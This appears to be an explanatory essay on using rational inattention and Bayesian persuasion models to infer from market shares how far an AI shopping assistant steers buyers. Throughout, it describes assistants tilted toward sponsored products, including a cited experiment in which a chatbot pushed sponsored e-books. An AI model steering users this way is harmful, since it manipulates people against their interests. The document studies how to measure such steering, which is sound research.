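# Inferring an AI assistant's influence on users' choices with models of rational inattention and Bayesian persuasion

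## The question, and the two theories behind it

Economists have two theories about people who must choose before they know exactly what their options are worth. Rational inattention is about how much such a person chooses to learn. Bayesian persuasion is about how another party, with its own interests, decides what information the person gets. Both apply to someone who asks an AI assistant which headphones to buy, because that person can look further but also depends on what the assistant mentions. Together, the theories are a natural starting point for measuring how far assistants shift people's choices.

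Suppose an assistant starts to recommend one brand of headphones, and sales of the brand rise in the regions where people use the assistant. An analyst who has only the sales figures wants to know how much of the rise comes from the advice. Some buyers would have bought the brand anyway, and others asked the assistant because they had already half decided to buy it. The price may also have fallen in the same month.

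Data close to this already exist. *ChatGPT referrals converted better than paid social in an online retail study* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that Maximilian Kaiser and Christian Schulze tracked visits and orders at 973 online shops from August 2024 to July 2025. More than 50,000 orders followed a referral from ChatGPT, compared with 164 million from traditional channels. Near the end of that period, visitors from ChatGPT were more likely to place an order than visitors from paid social media, but less likely than visitors from most other channels. These figures don't measure the effect of ChatGPT's advice, because a visitor may have decided on the purchase before consulting it. The question concerns many consumers. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) cites estimates that 30 to 45 percent of US consumers use generative AI to research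 and compare products.

### Two effects, and the persuasion rate

"How much did the advice change people's choices?" can refer to two effects. The total effect is the difference between the choices people make with the assistant and without it. The effect of steering is the difference between their choices when the advice is tilted toward an option and when the same assistant gives neutral advice.

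An assistant's steering can change what people buy even when its total effect on sales is zero. Suppose 20 of every 100 buyers pick the brand when no assistant is available. A neutral assistant mentions that the ear pads wear out quickly, and the number falls to 12. A tilted assistant leaves this out, and the number returns to 20. The tilted assistant's total effect is zero, but its steering has moved 8 buyers in every 100. A regulator worried about hidden advertising would want to know about those 8, but comparing sales with and without the assistant would not reveal them.

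Both effects are differences in percentage points, and 8 points is a larger feat when few people are left to win over. Researchers who study media and advertising therefore often report a persuasion rate: of the people who would not otherwise have made a choice, the fraction whom the message moves to make it. Jun and Lee (2018), in *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion*, write Y(1) for what a person does after receiving the message (1 for the promoted choice, 0 for anything else) and Y(0) for what the same person would do without it. The persuasion rate is then

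θ = P( Y(1) = 1 | Y(0) = 0 ).

Nobody can watch the same person both with and without the message. Jun and Lee get around this with an assumption called monotonicity, that the message never drives anyone away from the promoted choice. The rate then follows from two shares:

θ = [ P(Y(1) = 1) − P(Y(0) = 1) ] / [ 1 − P(Y(0) = 1) ].

For the steering in the headphone example, this gives (0.20 − 0.12) / (1 − 0.12), or about 9 percent. Monotonicity can fail for an assistant, since a user who senses a sales pitch may drop a product they would have bought. The formula then understates how many people the message persuaded, because it subtracts those the message put off.

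Some authors use "persuasion rate" to mean the raw share of people who choose a promoted item. Salvi and colleagues use it this way in an experiment where participants picked an e-book from a catalog. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the titles as sponsored. When a chatbot was instructed to push the sponsored titles, 61.2 percent of participants chose one, compared with 26.8 percent when it only placed those titles first and described them neutrally. Steering therefore raised the share by about 34 percentage points, which gives a persuasion rate, in the sense used here, of (0.612 − 0.268) / (1 − 0.268), or 47 percent. This may be a little low, because placing the sponsored titles first already favors them slightly.

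### Rational inattention: learning at a price

The headphone buyer's belief about the product before any advice or search is the prior, which is correct if it matches the true frequencies. The belief after learning something is the posterior, which is calculated from the prior using Bayes' rule. Suppose the buyer thinks the headphones are equally likely to be good or bad, and a review site is right 80 percent of the time in either case. Of 100 such products, the site gives favorable reviews to 40 of the 50 good ones and 10 of the 50 bad ones. Since 40 of the 50 favorable reviews are for good products, the posterior probability that the headphones are good is 80 percent after a favorable review. It is 20 percent after an unfavorable one.

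Entropy measures how uncertain a belief is. If a belief gives probability p_k to each possible state of the world k, its entropy is H = −Σ p_k log p_k, measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. A 50–50 belief has an entropy of 1 bit, an 80–20 belief has 0.72 bits, and a certain belief has 0. Reading the review therefore lowers the buyer's uncertainty by 0.28 bits on average, and this average reduction is called the mutual information between the review and the truth. A site that was right 90 percent of the time would provide 0.53 bits, nearly twice as much.

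Christopher Sims brought this measure into the economics of attention. In *Implications of rational inattention*, Sims (2003) treated a person as a communication channel of finite capacity, which limits how much their actions can depend on what they observe. In *Rational inattention*, Sims (2005) stressed that people leave freely available information unused because they can process only so much of it. Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2021) explain in their review of the field, *Rational Inattention*, that Sims originally set a hard limit on capacity, whereas later work commonly assigns a cost to information. This cost is λ times the mutual information, where λ is the unit cost of information. People can then process more information when more is at stake, which a fixed limit would not allow.

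Suppose, for example, that good headphones are worth $100 to the buyer, bad ones nothing, and a familiar alternative $50 for certain, all after subtracting the purchase price. Suppose also that each bit of information costs $25. A buyer who learns enough to be right 80 percent of the time gets an option worth $65 on average and pays $6.95 for the information, which leaves $58.05. Being right 90 percent of the time raises the average value to $70, but the information costs $13.28, which leaves only $56.72. The rationally inattentive buyer stops at 80 percent.

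In 2015 Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, worked out what such a person does with any finite list of options and any prior. If the true values of the options are v = (v_1, …, v_N), the probability that the person chooses option j is

P_j(v) = P_j⁰ exp(v_j/λ) / Σ_k P_k⁰ exp(v_k/λ).

The term P_j⁰ is the unconditional choice probability, the chance of choosing j averaged over all the values the options might turn out to have. The prior enters the formula through this term, so an option that looked promising beforehand has a high P_j⁰ and gets chosen fairly often even when it is poor. The person's own optimization determines P_j⁰ once the prior and λ are fixed. The higher the cost λ, the less closely choices follow true values. At λ = 0 the person always picks the best option, and as λ grows without limit the person picks whatever looked best beforehand. If all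 the options look alike beforehand, the P_j⁰ are equal and cancel, which leaves the multinomial logit, a standard model of consumer demand.

In the headphone example, P⁰ is one half, and the formula gives an 80 percent chance of buying the headphones when they are good and 20 percent when they are bad. (The formula uses natural logarithms, so $25 per bit corresponds to a λ of about $36.) Halving the cost of information changes these chances to 94 and 6 percent. If the cost stays at $25 per bit but the prior rises from 50 to 60 percent, P⁰ rises to two thirds, and the chance of buying becomes 89 percent for good headphones and 33 percent for bad ones. At a prior of 80 percent, the buyer stops looking and always buys.

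An assistant could plausibly change either quantity, by making a product sound promising or by making it easier to find out the truth. Maćkowiak and colleagues point out that a bias toward an option, expressed in P⁰, works in the formula just like a constant addition to the option's value. Someone who sees only purchases can therefore easily mistake a buyer's belief about a product for a taste for it. For example, raising the prior from 50 to 60 percent has the same effect on choices as adding $25 to the value of the headphones while leaving P⁰ at one half.

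How far to trust the formula depends on how well the entropy cost describes the way people learn. Matějka and McKay motivate it with a person who learns by asking yes-or-no questions at a fixed cost per question, so the cost of information is proportional to the expected number of questions. This describes someone reading product pages fairly well, but it fits less well when someone has to wear the headphones for a month to find out whether they hurt. Sims had already made a similar distinction, noting that a clinical trial, a focus group and a step outside to check for rain can each yield one bit, though we wouldn't expect them to cost the same. With a different cost function, people would still make mistakes and respond to stakes, but Maćkowiak and colleagues note that their choices would no longer follow the exact logit form. The restriction to a finite list of options matters less, because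 Engh (2026) has since extended the main results to arbitrary sets of options.

### Bayesian persuasion: the prosecutor and the judge

So far the buyer has been learning alone. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) asked what happens when an interested party, the sender, designs the information that a fully rational receiver gets. Their example is a prosecutor who wants convictions and a judge who wants correct verdicts. Both know that 30 percent of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 50 percent. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate (whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to run) and must by law report the full outcome.

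Without an investigation, the judge acquits everyone, since guilt is less likely than innocence. If the investigation always uncovers the truth, the judge convicts the 30 guilty defendants in every 100. The prosecutor can get more convictions with a less accurate investigation, one that returns "guilty" for all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones, and "innocent" for the other 40. Half of the 60 defendants with a "guilty" result are guilty, so the judge's posterior probability of guilt for each of them is 50 percent, just enough to convict. The judge therefore convicts 60 defendants in every 100, despite knowing that 70 are innocent.

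The prosecutor tells no lies, and the judge knows how the investigation's results depend on the truth. The judge also knows that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions, and discounts a "guilty" result accordingly. This knowledge limits the prosecutor to 60 convictions out of 100. Averaged over the results, the judge's posterior has to equal the prior (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3), so if some results raise the judge's suspicion, others must lower it. A judge who wrongly believed the investigation was infallible would convict on any "guilty" result, and the prosecutor could choose an investigation that returns "guilty" for all 100 defendants.

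The sender's rule, called the persuasion strategy, sets how likely each signal is in each state of the world. The sender commits to the rule before learning the result and cannot distort or hide it afterwards. Kamenica and Gentzkow proved that a sender can gain as much by recommending actions that the receiver then takes as by using more elaborate signals.

The same reasoning applies to an assistant. Suppose the headphones suit 30 of 100 users, and a user buys only if the chance that they suit is at least 50 percent. Without an assistant, nobody buys. A neutral assistant that recommends the headphones to exactly the users they suit produces 30 sales. An assistant that follows the prosecutor's rule produces 60, half of them mistakes. The total effect of this tilted assistant, compared with no assistant, is 60 percentage points. The effect of steering, compared with neutral advice, is 30 points.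 The corresponding persuasion rates are 60 percent and 43 percent, the latter because 30 of the 70 users who would not have bought under neutral advice now buy.

Unlike most shoppers, the judge has no other source of information. *Identification and Estimation of A Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model* (Liao, 2020) combined the two theories by letting people learn more for themselves, at a cost, after hearing from a persuader.

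### Identification, and what market data leave out

Even with a model, an analyst has to ask whether the data could ever determine the quantity of interest. Econometricians call this question identification and treat it separately from sample size. *The Identification Zoo* (Lewbel, 2018) starts from what one could know with unlimited data of a given type. A quantity is point identified if that knowledge and the model determine a single value for it, and partially identified if they only narrow it to a range. For instance, when a coin flip decides who gets a treatment, the average effect is point identified as the difference between the average outcomes of the treated and the untreated. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) explains that more data can fix statistical imprecision, but an identification problem calls for better data. Stronger assumptions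 can also narrow a range to a single value, but they make the result less credible.

The persuasion rate is a good example. Suppose the headphone brand has 35 percent of sales in regions with the assistant and 20 percent in regions without it, and that chance alone decided which regions got the assistant. The effect of having the assistant available is then point identified at 15 percentage points. The persuasion rate for all buyers is not point identified, because it supposes that everyone consults the assistant, and the analyst knows neither how many buyers did nor how the others would have responded. Under the assumption of monotonicity, Jun and Lee's results put the rate between 19 and 100 percent. If a survey shows that 60 percent of buyers in regions with the assistant used it and nobody elsewhere did, the upper limit drops to 69 percent. The range is still wide because the buyers who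 didn't use the assistant might have been easy or impossible to persuade, and data from more regions would not settle which.

Shares like these are typical market-level data. A market is a town, region or period, and a market share is the fraction of people in it who choose an option. Such data often include prices, product features, the population's education or income, and whether a persuader was present, but they don't include who chose what. If the brand has a 35 percent share and 60 percent of buyers use the assistant, its share among users could be anything from zero to 58 percent. Inferring the behavior of groups from totals is called ecological inference. According to Manski, the recognition that it yields only ranges goes back to a 1953 numerical example by the sociologists Otis Dudley Duncan and Beverly Davis.

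Market-level data also leave out what the assistant told its users. Comparing regions with and without the assistant can at best give its total effect. Isolating the effect of steering requires either some regions with a neutral version of the same assistant or a model that predicts what users would choose with one. The data don't include how the choices turned out either. A 60 percent conviction rate could come from the prosecutor's selective investigation when 30 percent of defendants are guilty, or from a perfectly honest investigation when 60 percent are.

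## Theory: how market shares can reveal a persuader

An analyst with market-level data doesn't see what the assistant told its users and has to infer it from their choices. In the 2020 model, Liao does this by comparing markets without a persuader to markets with one. The analyst first uses the shares in markets without a persuader to infer what people believe beforehand and how they learn on their own. The next step is to look for the persuasion strategy that would lead people with those beliefs to choose as they did in the markets with a persuader.

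As a worked example, suppose the headphone brand ships a different batch to each town, and 30 percent of the batches are good. Everyone knows this figure, but nobody knows which kind of batch their own town received. Students, like the earlier buyer, value good headphones at $100, bad ones at nothing and the familiar alternative at $50. Commuters value the headphones at $25 more than students do, whether the batch is good or bad. Information still costs $25 per bit.

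### The order of events

The persuader in Liao's model first commits to a strategy that everyone knows. Each market then gets its state (here, a good or bad batch), and the persuader sends a signal that people take in without effort. They update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, decide how much effort to put into learning more, and choose. The signal therefore changes the problem that Matějka and McKay solved only by replacing the prior with the belief people hold after the signal.

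To see what this does to choices, start with a student who has no assistant and does some research. Matějka and McKay proved that an optimal learner ends up with only one belief for each option chosen, because it is wasteful to pay for a distinction that doesn't affect the choice. A student who buys the headphones is 80 percent sure that they are good, and a student who turns them down thinks the chance is 20 percent. With the entropy cost, these two end points stay put when the starting belief changes, and only the number of students who arrive at each one moves. Beliefs after research must average out to the belief before it, so a student who starts from a probability μ between 0.2 and 0.8 buys with probability

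P⁰ = (μ − 0.2) / 0.6.

At μ = 0.3, one sixth of students buy, or about 17 percent. A student who starts with a belief below 20 percent neither looks nor buys, and one who starts above 80 percent buys without looking. Commuters have more to gain from the headphones, so their end points are lower, at about 7 and 53 percent, and half of them buy at μ = 0.3.

With an honest assistant, which recommends the headphones only in the good towns, students buy in exactly those towns, so their average share is 30 percent. A company that only wanted sales could do better, though not as well as the prosecutor. Under the prosecutor's rule (recommend in all 30 good towns out of 100, and in 30 of the 70 bad ones), a student who hears a recommendation is only 50 percent sure that the town is good, and so does some research. The company's best strategy with students is to recommend in all the good towns and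 in about 11 percent of the bad ones. A recommendation then raises the student's belief to exactly 80 percent, which is just enough for the student to buy without doing research, and the average share is 37.5 percent.

Matysková and Montes (2021), in *Bayesian Persuasion With Costly Information Acquisition*, analyzed the general version of this game. They found that it can be solved as ordinary Bayesian persuasion with the added constraint that the receiver never learns anything further. The receiver's option to learn more hurts the sender even though the receiver doesn't use it. It can even leave the receiver worse off than if no other source of information existed.

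All of this assumes that the receiver can absorb the signal without effort. *Persuasion with Rational Inattention* (Bloedel and Segal, 2019) instead assumes that attending to the signal takes effort. The receiver knows the sender's strategy and decides how closely to attend to the signal before it arrives. The receiver then forms a perception, which may be a garbled version of the signal, and the effort is proportional to the mutual information between the two. Part of this effort goes to learning about the state, and the rest goes to tracking noise in the signal itself. The receiver has no other source of information.

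The difference matters when inferring an assistant's strategy from market shares. If students have to pay the usual $25 per bit to take in the honest assistant's messages, they are in the same position as students who research the batch directly, and they buy 17 percent of the time, as they would with no assistant. An analyst who assumed that messages were free would see no change in the average share and wrongly conclude that the assistant had told students nothing they would act on. The assistant's advice was perfect, but students found it too much trouble to follow closely.

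Bloedel and Segal (2021) point out in the later abstract of *Persuading a Rationally Inattentive Agent* that the sender can no longer just recommend an action, because the receiver would sometimes ignore the recommendation. A sender whose interests differ from the receiver's may prefer to distract the receiver with detail. In *Designing Disclosure for an Inattentive Audience*, Bloedel describes an online retailer that maximizes revenue by showing shoppers so much information that they make more mistakes. For some forms of the attention cost, such a retailer can even gain by changing the wording or color of a product description without changing its content, which would make no difference if messages took no attention to process. Liao's timing seems to describe a one-line recommendation reasonably well, while Bloedel and Segal's is closer to a long product comparison that the user skims.

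### Step one: towns without the assistant

The analyst first tries to recover each group's unconditional choice probabilities, the product's value in each market, and the prior from markets without a persuader. The utility shock is the part of the product's value that varies from market to market and that the analyst cannot observe directly. In the example, it is the quality of the batch.

A market's share is a weighted average of the choices of the groups who live there. If w_d is the fraction of the population in group d, then

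s_j = Σ_d w_d P_{j,d}(v).

The right-hand side depends on the unknown values v, but averaging over many markets removes them and leaves each group's unconditional choice probability, P⁰_{j,d}. So among markets with the same composition,

average of s_j = Σ_d w_d P⁰_{j,d}.

This is a linear regression of shares on the composition of the population, and its coefficients are the unconditional choice probabilities. The brand's average share is 23.3 percent in towns where 20 percent of the people are commuters and the rest students, and 43.3 percent in towns where 80 percent are commuters. Extending the line in both directions gives 16.7 percent for a town of students and 50 percent for a town of commuters. The regression doesn't require data on what any individual bought. It avoids the usual problem of ecological inference by assuming that composition is unrelated to the shocks. If the brand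 sent its better batches to towns with many commuters, the regression would overstate how much more likely commuters are than students to buy the brand.

The next task is to find the shock in each town. With a single group there is a closed form, which follows from dividing the logit formula for option j by the one for the alternative, option 0, and taking logarithms:

(v_j − v_0)/λ = ln(s_j/s_0) − ln(P_j⁰/P_0⁰).

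Suppose every town has only students. The analyst sees a share of 44.4 percent in some towns, 4.8 percent in the others, and 16.7 percent on average. The odds of buying are 0.8 in the high-share towns and 0.2 at the average share. The odds in the high-share towns are thus four times as high, so the headphones there are worth ln 4, or 1.39, more than the alternative in units of λ. In the other towns the odds are a quarter of those at the average share, so the headphones are worth 1.39 less. With λ at about $36, these differences are the $50 gains and losses the example started with.

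With several groups in each town, no such formula exists, but the analyst can find the shock by trial and error. In a town with 60 percent commuters and a share of 71 percent, for example, the analyst might first guess that the headphones are worth the same to students as the alternative. That guess implies a share of about 47 percent, which is too low, so the analyst raises it by the difference between the logarithms of the actual and implied shares and tries again. Liao proved that a procedure of this kind is a contraction mapping, which means that each round brings the guess closer to a single solution, wherever it starts. Given the choice probabilities and the groups' tastes, only one set of shocks could therefore have produced each set of shares.

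After doing this for every town, the analyst has a distribution of shocks, with good headphones in 30 percent of towns and bad ones in 70 percent. If we assume that people's beliefs are correct, this distribution is also their prior. The market shares themselves don't support that assumption.

The trial-and-error procedure took the groups' tastes as given, and further restrictions on averages have to supply them. One is standard in demand estimation: the unobserved shocks must average zero whatever the observed features of the products. The other comes from rational inattention. Since P_j⁰ is itself the average of P_j(v), dividing the logit formula by P_j⁰ and averaging over markets has to give exactly one. For every group and every option that the group sometimes chooses,

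average of [ exp(v_j/λ) / Σ_k P_k⁰ exp(v_k/λ) ] = 1.

Suppose the analyst already has the students' values and guesses that commuters value the headphones no more than students do. Given the commuters' choice probability of 50 percent, the formula then predicts that they buy 80 percent of the time in good towns and 20 percent in bad ones. That averages to 38 percent, which contradicts the 50 percent from the regression. The two figures agree only if commuters value the headphones $25 more than students do.

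With one group, however, the restriction doesn't constrain the shares, because the expression in brackets is just s_j/P_j⁰ and the condition only repeats that P_j⁰ equals the average share. The analyst can find a prior and a set of values to fit almost any collection of shares, whether or not people were rationally inattentive. Liao (2024), in *Identification of a rational inattention discrete choice model*, proved a related result, that for every standard discrete choice model, in which people know exactly what they are getting, some model with costly information fits the data equally well. Distinguishing the two kinds of model requires outside variation in which options are available. Step one is better understood as measuring beliefs, assuming the theory is true, than as testing the theory.

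### Step two: towns with the assistant

In a town with the assistant, the share depends on both the batch and what the assistant said about it. The analyst observes neither, so the inversion from step one doesn't work, and Liao uses averages again.

The analyst writes down a family of possible strategies with a few adjustable parameters, such as the chance of a recommendation when the batch is good and the chance when it is bad. For any one strategy in the family, the prior from step one and Bayes' rule give the belief that follows each signal σ, and solving the learning problem from that belief gives each group's choice probability, P⁰_{j,d}(σ). The average share that the strategy would produce is

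average of s_j = Σ_d w_d Σ_σ Pr(σ) P⁰_{j,d}(σ).

The analyst fits the model with the generalized method of moments, choosing the parameters that bring its predictions as close as possible to the average shares in the data. Liao splits the estimation into two steps to keep the computation manageable. A single step would require searching over tastes, beliefs and strategies all at once and solving every group's learning problem again for each combination. The drawback is that any error in the estimated prior carries over into the estimated strategy.

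Several strategies may fit the data equally well. In the example, the honest assistant and one that follows the prosecutor's rule both lead to an average share of 30 percent among students. The honest one sells to every student in 30 towns out of 100. The other recommends the headphones in 60 towns, where students then do their own research and half of them buy. A fifth of the headphones bought under the prosecutor's rule are bad.

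| Assistant's strategy, per 100 towns (30 good, 70 bad) | Average share among students | Average share among commuters |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 17% | 50% |
| Recommends in the 30 good towns only | 30% | 30% |
| Recommends in 27 good towns and 3 bad ones | 30% | 30% |
| Recommends in all 30 good towns and 30 bad ones | 30% | 56% |

Limiting the number of parameters partly solves this problem. One group choosing between two options supplies a single average share, which can't determine two parameters and may not determine even one. Suppose the analyst knows that the assistant always recommends the headphones in good towns, and needs to find only how often it recommends them in bad ones. As false recommendations increase from zero, the students' share first rises from 30 to 37.5 percent because students trust the recommendations, then falls because they stop trusting them. Any average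 between 30 and 37.5 percent could therefore come from either a fairly honest assistant or a much less honest one.

Adding another group, commuters, helps more. At a belief of 50 percent, commuters are nearly convinced, and 93 percent of them buy after a recommendation under the prosecutor's rule. Their average share is 56 percent, well above the 30 percent that the honest assistant would produce, so their share distinguishes the two assistants, which the students' share does not do. But an assistant that makes a few mistakes in each direction still looks the same as a perfectly honest one in both groups. Variation in the product can replace additional groups. If the price fell by $25 in some towns, students there would behave like commuters, providing another average to match.

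This works only if the assistant uses the same strategy with both groups, or with buyers at both prices. A persuader who wanted sales would have reason to treat them differently. Its best number of false recommendations per 70 bad towns is 7.5 with students and about 26 with commuters. If the assistant tailored its advice this way, each group would add its own unknowns as well as its own average share, so the analyst would gain little from observing both.

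Some advice does not change average market shares. For example, an assistant's signals might raise the believed probability of a good batch to 50 percent in a third of towns and lower it to 20 percent in the rest. The average shares would still be 17 percent for students and 50 percent for commuters, the same as with no assistant. The averages within the good towns and within the bad ones would also be unchanged. The assistant has only given people information they would otherwise have gathered themselves, which saves them effort without changing how often they buy. A finding of no effect on choices would be correct, but it would not mean that people had ignored the assistant.

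If the analyst finds a single strategy, they can estimate the effect of steering. Suppose the commuters' share is 56 percent with the assistant and 50 percent without it, a total effect of 6 points, and the analyst infers from the data that the assistant follows the prosecutor's rule. The analyst then replaces that rule with an honest strategy, solves the model again, and finds that the share would have been 30 percent. Steering therefore accounts for 26 points, and the persuasion rate relative to neutral advice is about 37 percent. No town in the data had an honest assistant, so the 30 percent figure comes entirely from the model.

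Liao developed the method for the US presidential election of 2000, when some towns had Fox News and others didn't. The IDEAS database page *Moyu Liao* lists the 2020 paper only as a working paper and records no citations of it, though IDEAS can trace citations for only a minority of works. The 2024 article in the *Journal of Econometrics* also studies Fox News but uses a simpler method, comparing voters' prior beliefs with and without the channel. This comparison doesn't require finding a unique strategy, but it can't separate steering from the total effect, because a difference in beliefs doesn't show which messages caused it.

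### What has to be true

The two steps rest on a number of assumptions, some of which Liao makes about people and others about the persuader or the markets.

- The persuader's signal reaches everyone in the market, and they absorb it for free. Suppose only 40 percent of students consult the honest assistant. Their average share is then 22 percent, and an analyst looking at students alone could conclude that the assistant recommends the headphones in all the good towns and in 54 of every 70 bad ones. People who have access to an AI assistant would all have to use it for the choice in question, and read what it wrote.

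- Everyone knows the persuader's strategy and discounts the signals accordingly. If students wrongly believed that an assistant following the prosecutor's rule was honest, they would buy in 60 towns out of 100. No strategy can produce more than 37.5 percent among students who understand it, so the analyst would find nothing that fits. Users of an AI assistant would need to know how often it recommends products that are bad for them, and to revise that figure whenever the company changed the model.

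- People share one prior, and it is correct. Otherwise the analyst mistakes beliefs for tastes: students who wrongly put the chance of a good batch at 60 percent would look just like commuters in the data. For an AI assistant, this means that people know how often products of a given kind turn out well before they ask, although not knowing may be the reason they ask.

- The prior is the same in markets with and without the persuader. Step two has no other source for it, so any difference in beliefs or in the quality of the products ends up in the estimated strategy. The regions or months in which people use an AI assistant would have to resemble the others in everything that affects what the options are worth.

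- The unit cost of information is also the same in both sets of markets. An AI assistant that answers follow-up questions might make a user's own research cheaper, and the analyst would then misread some of that change as the effect of its recommendations.

- So is the choice set. An AI assistant could not introduce users to a brand that they had never considered, which may be one of the main things people want from it.

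- There is one persuader, who uses one strategy. All the AI assistants available in a market, in all their versions and with whatever they remember about each user, would have to follow the same rule for turning facts into recommendations.

- Given the state of each market, signals are independent across groups and across markets. Many markets then provide many separate draws, and their average settles down to the one that the strategy implies. When a company updates an AI assistant, its answers may change everywhere on the same day, in which case a thousand towns could amount to little more than one observation.

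- Everyone in a market faces the same utility shock. Groups can differ in their tastes in ways the model allows for, but a batch can't be good for one student and bad for another in the same town. Much of what an AI assistant offers is advice on which product suits a particular person, and that is the kind of variation this assumption rules out.

- Liao sets λ to 1. Shares reveal values only relative to λ, so doubling both would leave every choice as it was, and the normalization by itself costs nothing beyond the ability to state results in dollars. Comparing an AI assistant's effect on two groups of users in these units does require that both groups find information equally costly, and how much the data can reveal when λ is unknown is a separate problem.

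## Theory: one market share, three possible causes

Liao's method assumes that people's prior beliefs and their unit cost of information are the same with and without the assistant. If the assistant lowers that cost, or an advertising campaign in the same month makes people too optimistic about a product, the market share can be exactly what persuasion would have produced.

### A buyer who can check

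Matysková and Montes give an example of a buyer considering a music record that may or may not suit them. We can use the same payoffs for headphones, which are worth 1 more than the familiar alternative if they suit the user and 1 less if they don't. In every town, the headphones suit 30 percent of users. Users know this figure but not whether the headphones suit them. The unit cost of information is λ = 1, with entropy in natural logarithms. This cost is slightly higher relative to the stakes than it was for the students.

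A rule in Caplin, Dean and Leahy (2018), in *Rational Inattention, Optimal Consideration Sets and Stochastic Choice*, determines how sure users become before they choose. Let h be the probability that the headphones suit a user who has done some research and decided to buy, and l the same probability for a user who has done some research and decided against. If the headphones suit the user, buying pays 1 more than not buying, and if they don't, it pays 1 less. The rule then requires

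h / l = exp(1/λ) and (1 − h) / (1 − l) = exp(−1/λ).

The solution is

l = 1 / (1 + exp(1/λ)) and h = 1 − l.

At λ = 1 these are 0.269 and 0.731. Like the students' end points, they don't depend on the starting belief, a property that Caplin and Dean (2013), in *Behavioral Implications of Rational Inattention with Shannon Entropy*, call locally invariant posteriors. For a starting belief μ between the two values,

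share = (μ − 0.269) / 0.462.

At μ = 0.3, only 6.7 percent of users buy. Most do a little research, become slightly more doubtful and stay with the alternative.

A company that controls the assistant's advice and wants sales does best with a recommendation that users will follow without checking. In this example, the recommendation has to raise their belief that the headphones suit them to 0.731. Of every 100 users, the company can recommend the headphones to all 30 whom they suit and to 11 of the other 70, for a share of 41 percent. If users couldn't do research, the company could sell to 60 by following the prosecutor's rule, so their ability to check reduces sales by 19 per 100.

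### Three ways to reach 23.7 percent

Suppose an analyst sees a market share of 6.7 percent where there is no assistant and 23.7 percent where there is one. The difference is 17 percentage points, and if the assistant's advice caused all of it, the persuasion rate is 18 percent.

The assistant may persuade nobody but halve the cost of information. With λ = 0.5, users research until their belief reaches 0.119 or 0.881, and the share is (0.3 − 0.119) / 0.762, or 23.7 percent. They learn more than eight times as much as before, measured by the fall in entropy. Using a single λ is a simplification. *Right-Sizing Communication and Recommendation Set Size in AI-Assisted Search* (Dong, Jhunjhunwala and Kanoria, 2026) models two costs for the user of a shopping assistant, one for explaining what they want and another for comparing the recommended products. An assistant could reduce the second cost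 but add the first.

The market share could also come entirely from the assistant's advice, with research taking as much effort as before. Suppose the assistant recommends the headphones to 58 percent of the users they suit and to 9 percent of the others. A recommendation raises a user's belief that the headphones suit them to 0.731, and the lack of one lowers it to 0.166. Nobody does research after that, and the 23.7 percent who got a recommendation buy. The assistant isn't especially good at selling, since one that always judged the match correctly would sell to 30 percent of users.

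The same market share may also arise without any influence from the assistant. If an advertising campaign has led users to believe that the headphones suit 39.6 percent of people, they do as much research as that belief warrants. They then buy 51 percent of the time when the headphones suit them and 12 percent of the time when they don't. The true frequency is still 30 percent, so the share is again 23.7 percent. The assistant could cause the same mistaken belief if it praised the headphones to everyone and users took the praise at face value.

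| Situation | Share who buy | Buyers among users the headphones suit | Buyers among the others | Buyers whom the headphones suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant, correct prior | 6.7% | 16% | 3% | 73% |
| Assistant halves the cost of information | 23.7% | 70% | 4% | 88% |
| Assistant's advice changes beliefs | 23.7% | 58% | 9% | 73% |
| Users start out too optimistic | 23.7% | 51% | 12% | 64% |

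The last column shows how data on outcomes, such as how many buyers kept their headphones and liked them, would help distinguish the three explanations. When users start from a correct prior and do their own research, the fraction of buyers who are happy with the purchase depends only on λ and the stakes. Caplin and colleagues give an example in which one of ten products is good and buyers consider only three. The likeliest of the three has a 22 percent chance of being the good one beforehand and the least likely has 14 percent, but each turns out to be good in about 31 percent of the cases in which someone buys it. A rise in satisfaction is therefore a sign that information has become easier to get or that the advice is more accurate than the users' own research, while a fall is a sign of misplaced optimism. The overoptimistic users in the table expect to be right 73 percent of the time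 when they buy, but they are right 64 percent of the time.

However, outcome data can't separate every combination of causes. If λ falls to 0.76 and users also start from a mistaken belief of 0.37, the share is 23.7 percent and 73 percent of buyers are satisfied, exactly as with the persuasive assistant. An analyst who wrongly assumes that λ and the prior haven't changed will rarely discover the mistake from the shares, because at the assumed values some advice strategy can explain any share from 4 to 41 percent.

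Market shares from many towns would help distinguish the three causes if the headphones were good or bad for a whole town at once, as they are in Liao's model. If research had become easier, the share would be 70 percent in towns where the headphones were good and 4 percent where they were bad. If users were too optimistic, the shares would be 51 and 12 percent, and if the assistant drew its advice separately for each user, they would be 58 and 9 percent. The average across towns would still be the same in all three cases, so Liao's second step, which matches only averages, could not tell them apart.

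### Advice that leaves the share unchanged

The student example showed the opposite problem, in which advice only replaced the students' own research and left the average share unchanged. Suppose now that the headphones suit half of all users and λ is 1 again. Without an assistant, half of the users buy. If an assistant gives each user a hint that moves their belief to 0.4 or 0.6 with equal probability, 28 percent of the discouraged users and 72 percent of the encouraged ones buy, so the average is still 50 percent.

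Outcome data would not reveal the hints either. After a hint moves their belief to 0.4 or 0.6, users continue their research until it reaches 0.269 or 0.731, where it would have ended up anyway, so the headphones still suit 73 percent of buyers. The hints only cut users' research, by 18 percent. If the assistant's hints moved beliefs all the way to 0.269 or 0.731, users would do no research, and the share and the outcomes would still be the same. More accurate advice would show up in the outcomes, but an assistant that was always right would also leave the share at 50 percent, because the prior is even.

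Whether such hints change market shares depends on how many people get the same one. Suppose that a pair is good or bad for everyone in a town, and that half of the towns are good. Without an assistant, the share is 73 percent in good towns and 27 percent in bad ones. If the assistant draws a separate hint for each user, the encouraged and discouraged users in a town average out, and the shares stay at 73 and 27 percent. If everyone in a town gets the same hint, the share is 87 or 52 percent in a good town and 48 or 13 percent in a bad one, depending on the hint. The overall average is still 50 percent, but shares vary more between towns.

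Ui (2022), in *Optimal and Robust Disclosure of Public Information*, found a related pattern in a different model, where people choose quantities and respond to one another. When public information is more precise, people gather less of their own, the average action varies more, and individuals differ less from that average. If an assistant gives everyone the same answer, an analyst might therefore learn more about its influence from the variance of shares than from their mean. The analyst would learn little from the variance if the assistant's answers varied independently across users.

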